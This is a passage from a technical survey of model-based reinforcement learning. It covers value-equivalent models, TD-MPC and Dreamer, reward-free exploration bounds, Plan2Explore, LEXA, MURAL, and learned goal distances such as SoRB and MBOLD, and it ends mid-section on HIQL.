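Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they produce the same Bellman updates for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ represent the values the planner might use. A learned model that is value equivalent to the real environment can be wrong about everything else without affecting the plan.

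Suppose a robot moves among 100 positions in a room where ten lamps flicker on and off at random. The room has $100 \times 2^{10} = 102{,}400$ states. If the lamps affect neither movement nor reward, a model with 100 states gives the same updates as the full model for every value function that depends only on position. A small network can then use all its capacity to model the robot, which avoids objective mismatch. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes a similar case against classical model learning, and VPFlow, which trained its model only on returns, is a recent example of this advantage.

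The same model no longer suffices if the task changes so that the robot earns its reward by standing in the corner while the third lamp is on. The 100-state model merges states that differ only in whether that lamp is on, so a new reward predictor fitted to its latents would receive the same input in both cases and could not learn to tell them apart. The encoder has to learn again from the original images.

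Using the model for more tasks means adding functions to $\mathcal{V}$, and each addition rules out some models. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function and $\Pi$ contains policies that try every action in every state, only an exact model of the environment remains. For $v = 0$, the update returns the reward $r(s,a)$. For a $v$ that equals 1 at one state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, it returns $r(s,a) + \gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$. A model that matches both results for every choice of $s'$ must have the right rewards and transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know the later tasks therefore has a reason to train the model to predict everything, although a network of limited size can't do so perfectly.

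### TD-MPC adds a value at the end of a short plan

Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, combined a search at each decision with a learned value. Their system, TD-MPC, encodes the current observation as $z_0$, rolls out candidate action sequences in latents, and gives each one the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_\theta(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H Q_\theta(z_H, a_H).$$

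This is the general MPC objective with discounting, and its last term is the terminal value. The search resembles CEM, except that better sequences get more weight when the planner refits its Gaussian. A learned policy also contributes some candidate sequences. The agent executes one action and then plans again.

The two-room example shows how the terminal value helps the agent plan. The agent starts at A, ten steps from the goal, and plans five steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and no reward before then.

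| Where the five-step plan ends | Reward within the plan | Value of the final state | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Against the wall, opposite the goal | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The terminal value lets a five-step search find the first half of a ten-step route. Without it, both plans would score zero and nothing would favor the door. The doorway's score of 0.35 equals the optimal value of A, since $\gamma^5 \cdot \gamma^5 = \gamma^{10}$. If the terminal value were perfect, a one-step plan would be enough.

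A learned value always contains errors, and their effect on a plan's score depends on the planning horizon $H$. If the model is exact and the value estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, each plan's score is wrong by at most $\gamma^H \varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is $0.59\varepsilon$ for five steps and $0.12\varepsilon$ for twenty. A longer plan depends less on the value and more on the model, whose errors build up with every step. Hansen and colleagues use one-step plans early in training, when the model is still poor, and lengthen them as it improves.

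TD-MPC trains everything except its policy with one loss. For a recorded step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$, this loss is

$$c_1\big(R_\theta(z_i,a_i) - r_i\big)^2 + c_2\big(Q_\theta(z_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2 + c_3\big\lVert d_\theta(z_i,a_i) - h_{\theta^-}(s_{i+1})\big\rVert^2,$$

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{\theta^-}\big(z_{i+1}, \pi_\theta(z_{i+1})\big).$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the dynamics model, and $h_{\theta^-}$ and $Q_{\theta^-}$ are slowly updated copies of the encoder and the value network. The value term moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, which is called temporal-difference learning. If the planner visits a state because its estimated value is too high, the rewards that follow lower the estimate. VICE corrects its classifier in much the same way.

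Gradients from all three terms pass back through several predicted steps into the dynamics and the encoder. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting whole images wastes capacity on details such as shading, and they describe their latents as learned purely from rewards. That description is slightly too strong, because the $c_3$ term, like a JEPA's loss, compares a predicted latent with an encoded one and uses no reward. If $c_3$ were the only term, an encoder that gave every image the same latent could satisfy it perfectly. The reward and value terms prevent this, so removing the rewards, as the later DINO-WM study did with TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, removes much of what makes TD-MPC2's latents informative.

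TD-MPC2 keeps TD-MPC's reward model, terminal value and decoder-free latents, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025). Both methods maximise a score of the same form.

Dreamer uses nearly the same score at a different time. Its training target for an imagined trajectory that continues to the end is

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T,$$

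where $v$ is the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$, the recursion unrolls into the predicted rewards plus the discounted value of the last state, which is TD-MPC's score. Dreamer sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, so it also mixes in estimates from shorter rollouts. TD-MPC searches for actions with a high score whenever it has to act, while Dreamer trains an actor to produce such actions and then follows it without looking ahead.

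| System | What the world model learns to predict | How the agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Images, rewards and next latents | CEM on predicted rewards |
| DreamerV2 | Images, rewards, episode ends and next latents | Actor trained on imagined rollouts |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and policies | Tree search |
| TD-MPC | Rewards, values and next latents | Sampling search with a terminal value |

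These differences affect how much must be retrained for a new task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that a new goal does not necessarily require relearning the dynamics, although the parts that depend on the goal may have to change. PlaNet would need a new reward predictor. Dreamer would also need a new actor and critic, which it can train in imagination. MuZero's dynamics model may itself have to change, because the old task determined what it represents.

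### How much the reward shapes the model

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, depends on different gradients to shape its latents. They trained it on 14 tasks, stopping the gradients from image reconstruction in one variant and those from reward and value prediction in another. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks.

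*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the first DreamerV3 paper, describes a world model, critic and actor that learn at the same time without sharing gradients, so value gradients did not reach the world model's latents. The later ablation implies that this had since changed.

DreamerV3's results appear as learning curves, but two related experiments give scores. The DreamerV2 experiment covered 55 Atari games and measured each score as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1. The other, in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), used Crafter, a survival game that tests many abilities, to evaluate a variant of DreamerV3 that predicts latents instead of reconstructing images.

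| Model and measure | All gradients | No reward gradients | No image or latent-prediction signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, mean fraction of record | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 (image gradients stopped) |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter score | 16.2% | 12.7% | 3.2% (latent-prediction loss removed) |

In both cases the model depends far more on predicting observations or their latents than on predicting reward. Hafner and colleagues found that stopping DreamerV2's image gradients lowered the score on 51 of the 55 games. Stopping its reward gradients lowered 22 scores, raised 15 and left 18 within 5% of the original. They suggest that latents not fitted to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The 15 improvements are consistent with this, but each agent played the game it had trained on, so the experiment didn't test generalisation to new tasks.

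Removing reward gradients lowered Dreamer-CDP's score by 22%, compared with 4% for DreamerV2. This may be because a model that doesn't have to reconstruct the frame relies more on reward to learn which details to keep, but that remains a guess because the two experiments used different games and models. Dreamer-CDP also shows that reconstruction isn't the only way to supply the missing signal, since its score of 16.2% is statistically indistinguishable from DreamerV3's 14.5%.

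MuZero learns from values and policies as well as rewards, and it plays Atari well, so DreamerV2's score of 0.01 without image gradients doesn't show that a model can't learn from task signals alone. In that version of DreamerV2, the KL term still pushed the latents to be predictable, while only rewards and episode ends were left to keep them informative. Hafner and colleagues report a median score of 693% of a human gamer's for MuZero and 830% for DreamerV3. MuZero scored much higher on some games, such as Beam Rider, and much lower on others, such as Berzerk. The two agents also differ in search, size and computing budget, so the gap in their medians can't be attributed to reconstruction.

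Video Pinball shows how hard it is to tell which change to a world model improves its performance. DreamerV2 did badly at the game, and Hafner and colleagues suspected the image loss, because the ball fills only one pixel. DreamerV3 also reconstructs images, yet it scored 940,631, compared with MuZero's 775,304. Its reward and value gradients may have helped it represent the ball, or one of its many other changes may have done so.

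Stopping the reward gradients before they reach the encoder, as the ablations do, makes the world model's loss reward-free, but reward still influences its training data. The actor still seeks reward, and the model trains on whatever the actor encounters. If early rewards lead the agent elsewhere and it never reaches a game level, that level is missing from the data. Plan2Explore addressed this problem in 2020 by exploring before any task reward was known.

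### Dreamer 4 begins without rewards and adds them later

Dreamer 4 separates these influences more cleanly because it learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. The agent learned in three phases and never played the game during training.

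| Phase | What trains | Does reward enter? | Are the dynamics still training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model pretraining | An image encoder and decoder, then a transformer that predicts future latents | No | Yes |
| Agent finetuning | The transformer, with added outputs for actions and rewards | Yes, from events in the recordings | Yes, the video-prediction loss continues |
| Imagination training | The policy output and a new value output | Yes, as predicted rewards and values | No, the transformer is frozen |

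After pretraining, the world model is reward-free in both its data and its loss. It becomes reward-based in the second phase, when the same transformer also learns to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. The image encoder stays frozen once the dynamics start training, so the reward never alters the latents that enter the transformer. The value output is added in the third phase and can't alter the dynamics. Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole transformer in this phase helped slightly, but it required more compute, and the prediction losses had to continue so that the model kept its earlier abilities.

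Two further precautions keep the task from distorting the predictions. First, the tokens that carry the task can attend to the rest of the transformer, but the tokens that predict the future can't attend to them, so naming a different task doesn't directly change the predicted future. Second, the video-prediction loss uses only half of the training sequences after pretraining, the half sampled evenly from the recordings. In the other half, the player completes one of the tasks, and a model that learned its dynamics from those sequences would predict success too often.

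In the paper, "unlabelled" videos are those without recorded actions; the term doesn't refer to rewards. All of the main agent's recordings included actions. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours of it. They compared predicted frames with the real ones, and the model gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. The model can therefore learn most of what it knows about the game from video without actions or rewards.

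In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the finished Dreamer 4 agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained to copy the players' actions made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4's policy also did better than the Gemma agent before imagination training, when it too was only copying players, which suggests that video prediction had taught the transformer things useful for acting. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward-free phase, because by then the transformer had also trained on rewards.

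## 2020 to 2021: Exploring before the reward is known

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who had already explored Minecraft. An agent without such recordings has to collect its own data, and if it pursues a single reward while doing so, its model may predict poorly in the places that matter for the next task. In 2020 and 2021, researchers studied agents that explore first and receive their task afterwards. Theorists calculated how much more data this requires. Plan2Explore and LEXA, two systems that extend Dreamer, used this approach with camera images.

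### The cost of preparing for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formally defined reward-free exploration in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The same recordings must be good enough for every reward function, even one that an adversary designs. The fewer exploration episodes an algorithm needs, the better.

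Their own algorithm has five steps.

1. For each state $s$ and time step $h$, make up a reward that equals 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds policies that reach $s$ at that time as often as possible.
2. Put all these policies in one pool, and have each choose its action at random once it arrives.
3. Run policies drawn at random from the pool and record what happens.
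4. Estimate every transition probability by counting how often action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$.
5. When a reward function arrives, compute a policy for the estimated environment with any standard planner.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. The algorithm can safely neglect a state at step $h$ if no policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and reaching one can add at most $H$ to the total reward, so neglecting them all reduces the expected total reward by at most $SH \cdot H \cdot \delta = \epsilon/2$.

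Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. If the agent knows its reward function from the start, the number of episodes grows with $SA$ instead of $S^2A$. With 100 states, preparing for every possible reward therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes.

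The extra factor of $S$ comes from the transition probabilities. As Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) point out in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a full transition model has about $S^2A$ numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, whereas a reward function has only $SA$. An agent that knows its reward only needs the average value of the next state for each state and action, and errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel out in that average. These errors may not cancel if the reward can be anything.

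For example, suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with a probability of 1%, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If a reward function chosen in advance assigns a reward of 1 to 50 of those states and 0 to the rest, the agent's estimate of the average reward will typically be off by about 0.004. But if an adversary sees the data first and assigns a reward of 1 only to the states that came up more than 100 times, the errors are all overestimates, and the estimate is too high by about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes 100 times as many tries, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tries.

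This resembles the problem with value equivalence, where a model must represent more of the environment to be accurate for more value functions. When exploration happens before the reward is known, the model also needs more data.

The number of episodes needed depends heavily on whether an adversary can choose the rewards after seeing the agent's data. Zhang, Ma and Singla studied an agent that must later solve $N$ tasks whose rewards don't depend on what it recorded. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 at most triples the number of episodes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$ for a moderate number of tasks, which is essentially the best possible even when the agent knows the reward. The table leaves out $H$ and logarithms and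 uses 100 states and 4 actions.

| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One, known from the start | $SA/\epsilon^2$ | $400/\epsilon^2$ |
| A moderate number, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration | $SA/\epsilon^2$ | $400/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward, even an adversary's | $S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $40{,}000/\epsilon^2$ |

Hiding the reward therefore requires little extra exploration, and most of the extra is needed to guarantee good results for every reward. The situation of a robot owner who will ask for twenty chores is closer to the second row than the third.

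### When there are too many states to count

A camera can produce far more images than an agent could ever see, so bounds that grow with the number of states $S$ are of little use for world models that learn from images. Theorists have replaced the table of states with a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers. In a linear Markov decision process, both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of these features. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, however many states there are. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reduced this to $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ and proved that even an agent that knows its reward needs on the order of $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$. In this setting, the number of episodes needed therefore grows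 with $d^2$ whether or not the agent knows the reward.

*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) studied a related class of problems in which the transitions are a weighted mixture of $d$ known components. Its algorithm learns the weights, which define a simple world model, and the rewards don't have to be linear in any features.

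Wang, Du and colleagues also proved that reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes when the features can express the optimal Q-function but not the transitions, even if the transitions are deterministic. With a known reward, the same deterministic problems take only a polynomial number. Features that are good enough for computing values may therefore not be enough for exploring, which is a reason to train a model to predict what happens next as well as reward.

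### Agents that make their own reward

These algorithms all explore without a task reward, but they still use rewards. Jin and colleagues invent one for every state and step. The algorithm of Wang, Du and colleagues pays the agent for uncertainty, using

$$u(s,a) = \min\Big\{\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\Big\}, \qquad r(s,a) = \frac{u(s,a)}{H},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past visits, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If every state and action has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, then after $n$ visits the square root equals $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. Apart from the cap at $H$, the bonus falls to half after 3 visits and to a tenth after 99, so the agent moves on to less familiar places.

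Researchers call this an exploration bonus or an intrinsic reward. In this literature, "reward-free" means that the agent gathers data without a task reward. Maes and colleagues instead use the term for learning from observations without reward labels, whoever gathered them.

Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, applies the same idea to images. It adds five small networks to Dreamer's world model. Each takes the model's state $m_t$ and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image. The bonus is the variance of their predictions $\mu_k$, averaged over the numbers in the encoding:

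$$b_t = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mu_k(m_t, a_t)\big].$$

The networks start from different random weights, so they disagree about situations they haven't trained on and agree once they have seen enough examples.

A simpler bonus, often called curiosity, is the prediction error itself. If a screen in the room shows random static, a network can't predict the next frame, so the error never goes away. An agent that seeks error could then watch the screen forever. The five networks, however, would eventually all predict the average frame, so their disagreement and the bonus would disappear. Sekar and colleagues derive the disagreement bonus from information gain, which is the total uncertainty about the next image minus the part due to noise. Their networks assume a fixed amount of noise, so maximising information gain means maximising disagreement.

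During exploration, the bonus replaces the task reward in Dreamer's training cycle, so the actor learns in imagination to seek novelty before reaching it. After exploration, the system is given a reward function for a task. It uses the function to label the stored recordings with rewards, fits a reward predictor, and trains a new actor and critic in imagination. The agent can then attempt the task without practice.

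Sekar and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores can reach 1,000. The first row of the table gives average scores after 3.5 million steps of exploration, with no practice on the task. The second gives them after 1 million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice. Dreamer had the task reward throughout.

| Test | Dreamer | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions |
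|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, no practice | 695 | 564 | 489 | 342 |
| 8 tasks, some practice | 700 | 644 | 538 | 155 |

The paper describes the first result as almost matching Dreamer. On average, Plan2Explore scored 81% as much as Dreamer, but the gap varied widely between tasks. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, 433 to 337, and did much worse at making a four-legged robot walk, 183 to 921. Random actions produced better data than Plan2Explore for two tasks in which a robot finger turns an object.

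Another experiment shows why a lower score on one task might be worth accepting. Dreamer learned from data it had collected while training a two-legged robot, the cheetah, to run forward. When Sekar and colleagues then gave it rewards for running backward and for flipping in either direction, it did about as well as a model trained on random actions. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks. Because Dreamer's model reconstructed every image it saw, its failure on the new tasks is better explained by gaps in its data than by a loss that discarded information.

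### An explorer and a goal achiever

Plan2Explore needs someone to write a reward function for each task. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEXA, which accepts a goal image instead. LEXA trains two policies with the same world model. The explorer works like Plan2Explore and finds unfamiliar situations. The achiever takes an image from the recordings as its goal and practises reaching it, mostly in imagination. At test time, a user supplies a goal image and the achiever acts without further training.

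The achiever needs a reward for getting closer to the goal, and Mendonca and colleagues compared two that require no human labels. One is the cosine of the angle between the current latent and the goal's latent, which, like raw latent distance, compares latents directly. The other is a learned temporal distance. A network is trained to predict how many steps separate two points on an imagined trajectory. For pairs taken from different trajectories, its target is the largest possible distance, so the network also learns about goals that are far away.

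| Test environment | Goals reached with cosine distance | Goals reached with temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with movable objects | 6% | 38% |
| Robot arm with two blocks | 46% | 69% |
| Body poses, four-legged robot | 56% | 31% |
| Body poses, two-legged robot | 73% | 37% |

Temporal distance did better when the robot had to move objects. Cosine distance gives too much weight to the robot's own position, as pixel comparison does in visual foresight. Temporal distance gives more weight to the objects, because moving an arm takes few steps and so counts as a small difference. In the pose tasks, the goal is a pose of the robot's own body, so cosine distance works well from the start, while temporal distance has to be learned first.

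When Mendonca and colleagues removed the explorer, the agent no longer discovered the more difficult block tasks. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) improved the other source of data, the achiever's practice runs, by choosing goals for their value to exploration instead of at random.

LEXA also compared well with Plan2Explore on seven tasks where a goal image could be made to match the reward. It scored 957 to Plan2Explore's 331 at standing up with the two-legged robot, and 937 to 66 at a difficult reaching task. On four of the other five tasks, the scores were within 100 points of each other. However, all seven tasks involve reaching or holding a position. A still image can't show how fast a robot should run, so a reward function is a more natural way to specify the running tasks that Plan2Explore also attempted.

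### A known goal saves exploration

An agent that already has examples of success doesn't need to explore everywhere. VICE used such examples to train a goal classifier, but a classifier that becomes too accurate can make exploration harder. If it confidently labels every state the agent has visited as a failure, all of them get a reward near zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposed a classifier that gives unfamiliar states a partial reward.

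Their method uses conditional normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state $s$, the system asks how easily the classifier could accept either answer:

1. Add $s$ to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and note the probability $p_1$ that it now gives to success.
2. Add $s$ to the original data with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and note the probability $p_0$ that it gives to failure.
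3. Use $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the reward.

If the data contain many failures like $s$, one extra label isn't enough to make the classifier predict success for $s$, so $p_1$ is low. If nothing in the data resembles $s$, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is about a half.

The formula is simple when the classifier treats every state separately. Let $N$ be the number of times the agent has visited $s$, each of which counts as a failure, and let $G$ be the number of times $s$ appears among the success examples. Adding a success gives $p_1 = (G+1)/(N+G+1)$, and adding a failure gives $p_0 = (N+1)/(N+G+1)$. The reward is therefore

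$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0} = \frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

For a state that isn't among the examples, this equals $1/(N+2)$. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 after 8 visits, much like an exploration bonus. An ordinary classifier would estimate $G/(N+G)$, which is zero after a single visit. A neural network also gives higher scores to unfamiliar states that resemble the successes, which directs exploration toward them.

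Retraining a classifier twice for every state would take too long, so MURAL uses meta-training, as Xie and colleagues did for their five-photograph classifier. This gives MURAL starting weights from which one gradient step closely approximates full retraining.

Li, Gupta and colleagues tested MURAL in seven simulations: two mazes, three tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand moving an object. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often ended with better results. It also beat methods that reward only novelty, and matched or beat a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. By the end of training in a maze, the agent had visited only about 70% of the states, largely ignoring those that didn't lead towards the goal. MURAL performed poorly when its classifier served only as a novelty bonus alongside an ordinary classifier. The success examples were therefore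 also guiding exploration.

MURAL could skip part of the maze because the goal was known, but a later task might lie in that part. The classifier received the positions of robots and objects directly, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with images. MURAL trains a policy without a world model, and the experiments didn't combine its reward with imagined exploration.

### Exploration for newer world models

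*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) later compared several exploration bonuses on the DeepMind Control Suite and Craftax, a survival game. Curiosity methods produced the best world models for tasks the agent hadn't practised. When the agent received joint readings instead of images, models trained this way matched or nearly matched an agent trained on the task itself. The same was true with images of the two-legged robot. DreamerV3 generally did better than models that don't reconstruct their observations, both with joint readings and with images in Craftax, so these exploration methods may not transfer equally well to JEPAs.

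*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to the problem of random static by rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error, which it can't do with unpredictable noise. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses curiosity based on a world model to help a robot collect images that improve its vision, and *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds exploration to planning with latent world models.

LeWM and PLDM have no exploration phase. They train on fixed recordings, so their coverage is limited to what those recordings contain. In theory, reward-free exploration guarantees good plans because the algorithm is designed to visit every state that it can reach often enough. Removing reward labels from a dataset gives no such guarantee. Sobal and colleagues varied the coverage in their experiments with PLDM.

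Even recordings that visit every state may show only one action in each. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes the problem this causes for a JEPA planner, which has to compare many actions from the same state when its model may have been trained on the result of only one. The model's predictions for the other actions are then guesses, and more recordings of the same behaviour help only as far as that behaviour varies. The paper's solution, Fork-JEPA, adds recordings in which the agent carries out alternative actions from the same state. These amount to about 0.5% of the original data, and the planner stays the same.

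## 2019 to 2023: Distances and values learned without reward labels

Recordings without rewards still show how many steps an agent took to get from one frame to another. From 2019, researchers used this information to learn distances and value functions for any goal. LEXA, for example, learns a temporal distance from imagined trajectories. Most of the methods below learn from real trajectories, and several use reinforcement learning to train a true value function without reward labels.

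### Counting the steps between two frames

The simplest method trains a network to predict elapsed time. If frames $s_i$ and $s_j$ come from the same trajectory and $s_j$ comes later, $j-i$ steps separate them. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(d(s_i,s_j)-(j-i))^2\big].$$

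Trained to minimize this distance, a robot hand learned from camera images to turn a valve 180 degrees in 8 hours. A person set the goal by choosing the recent outcome closest to what they wanted, which they did ten times in all.

Predicting the average minimises squared error, so the network learns how long the recorded behaviour took on average, which can be much longer than necessary. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor and steps left or right at random, except that it always steps away from the end wall. It needs 100 steps on average to first reach a point 10 steps away. Short recordings lower the estimate by leaving out the slowest trips, but they don't reduce it to the length of the shortest path. Hartikainen and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting new data as the policy improves, which isn't possible with a fixed set of recordings.

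A Bellman backup computes the distance from neighbouring states instead. When actions have certain results,

$$d(s,g) = 1 + \min_a d(s',g), \qquad d(g,g)=0,$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. In the two-room example, one recording might go from A to the doorway in 5 steps and then wander off, while another goes from the doorway to the goal in 5 steps. No recording contains the whole route, but the backups give the doorway a distance of 5 and then A a distance of 10. Slower trips don't raise these numbers because the minimum ignores them.

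Elapsed time also leaves out failed attempts, since the network trains only on pairs in which the agent arrived. Hartikainen and colleagues compare a two-step path that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise traps the agent with a three-step path that always succeeds. The learned distances are 2 and 3 whatever $p$ is, so an agent that minimises distance takes the risky path. With $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.08$ for the risky path and $0.9^3 = 0.73$ for the safe one. The researchers therefore used the distance as a negative reward and summed it over the whole trajectory, so that getting trapped far from the goal lowers the total reward.

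### Searching a graph of remembered images

In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) learned shortest distances with Q-learning. The agent receives $-1$ at every step until it is close enough to the goal, so the optimal value is minus the fewest steps needed to get there. The environment's code decides what counts as close enough, so the method does use a success signal.

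SoRB treats stored images as the points of a graph, links pairs whose learned distance is short, and finds the shortest route through the graph. It has no model that predicts new frames. A goal-conditioned policy then travels from one image to the next along the route. A single badly underestimated distance creates a false shortcut, which the search will use, so SoRB combines the estimates of several value networks. Combining them raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points for goals at least 10 steps away.

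In simulated houses, SoRB reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away. In houses it had not trained in, it reached 40% of goals at that distance, while the same policy without the graph reached almost none. SoRB also did better than an earlier graph method that had learned its distances from random behaviour. The two methods' policies did equally well between neighbouring images, and SoRB's advantage came from its distances, which better predicted which goals the agent would reach.

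### MBOLD plans with a value learned from random behaviour

Tian and colleagues combined such a value with a world model in a method called MBOLD. They describe the method as learning "entirely from random, offline data without reward labels", and its distance function as "a value function with a self-supervised goal-reaching reward". In simulation, the data consisted of 10,000 episodes of random arm movements, each 30 steps long.

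1. Train a video model to predict the next frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions.
2. Take a recorded transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and choose another recorded image as its goal $g$.
3. Construct a reward that equals 1 if $s_{t+1}$ is the goal image and 0 otherwise.
4. Train a Q-function to minimise $\big(Q(s_t,a_t,g) - y\big)^2$. The target $y$ is 1 if the transition reaches the goal. Otherwise it is $\gamma$ times the Q-value of the best action in $s_{t+1}$.
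5. At test time, take a goal image from the user and let CEM search for the 13-step action sequence whose last predicted frame has the highest Q-value. Execute six actions and plan again.

The Q-value equals $\gamma$ raised to the number of remaining steps, so the highest value marks the shortest predicted route to the goal.

Two images picked at random almost never match, so random goals in step 2 would nearly always give a reward of 0. For half of each training batch, MBOLD instead uses hindsight relabelling, which takes the goal image from a little later in the same trajectory. The delay follows a geometric distribution with parameter 0.3, so about 30% of these goals are the next frame and earn a reward of 1.

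If all goals came from the same trajectory, the network would train only on goals that the agent reached and would underestimate the distance to others. So the other half of the batch uses hard negatives, which are images from any trajectory, chosen because the arm's joints are in nearly the same position. The objects are usually somewhere else, so the network can't estimate the distance from the arm alone. These goals may still be reachable, and their targets come from the Q-value of the next frame, as in any backup.

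Tian and colleagues also tested the Q-function without the video model, choosing the best of 100 random actions at each step.

| Task | Q-function with planning | Q-function only |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object, one in the scene | 55.2% | 19.2% |
| Push an object, three in the scene | 44.8% | 15.6% |
| Move the arm to a position | 94.4% | 31.8% |

The paper suggests that sparse rewards may make it hard to learn how much better one action is than another. A single action changes the distance by only a step or two, which the network's errors can easily hide, whereas 13-step plans can end in very different places.

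The researchers compared cost functions using the same video model and planner. On all the pushing tasks, the Q-function did better than regression on elapsed time and better than distance in an autoencoder's latent space. Regression was competitive on some of these tasks but often overestimated distances, even though the researchers capped its targets at 10 steps. Hard negatives helped most when the robot had to push an object and then move its arm away.

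On a real robot, MBOLD opened a drawer in 8 of 10 trials and closed it in 7 of 10. Planning with pixel error instead, using the same video model and planner, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 trials and never closed it. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the difference for closing is large. Matching the arm's position in the goal image reduces pixel error without closing the drawer. The learned distance function added about 5 hours of training to the video model's 30.

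### Avoiding actions that nobody recorded

The maximum in MBOLD's objective covers every possible action, including many that the recordings don't contain. If the network overrates one of them, no recorded outcome corrects the mistake, and the backups pass it on to earlier states. Tian and colleagues added a penalty that lowers the Q-values of random actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty raised the success rate for sliding a door from 41% to 58% but made no significant difference on the other tasks.

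Implicit Q-learning, introduced in 2021, removes the maximum. HIQL, a goal-conditioned version from 2023, fits a value function to recorded transitions using expectile regression, a lopsided squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}_{u<0}|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = r(s,g) + \gamma \bar V(s',g) - V(s,g).$$

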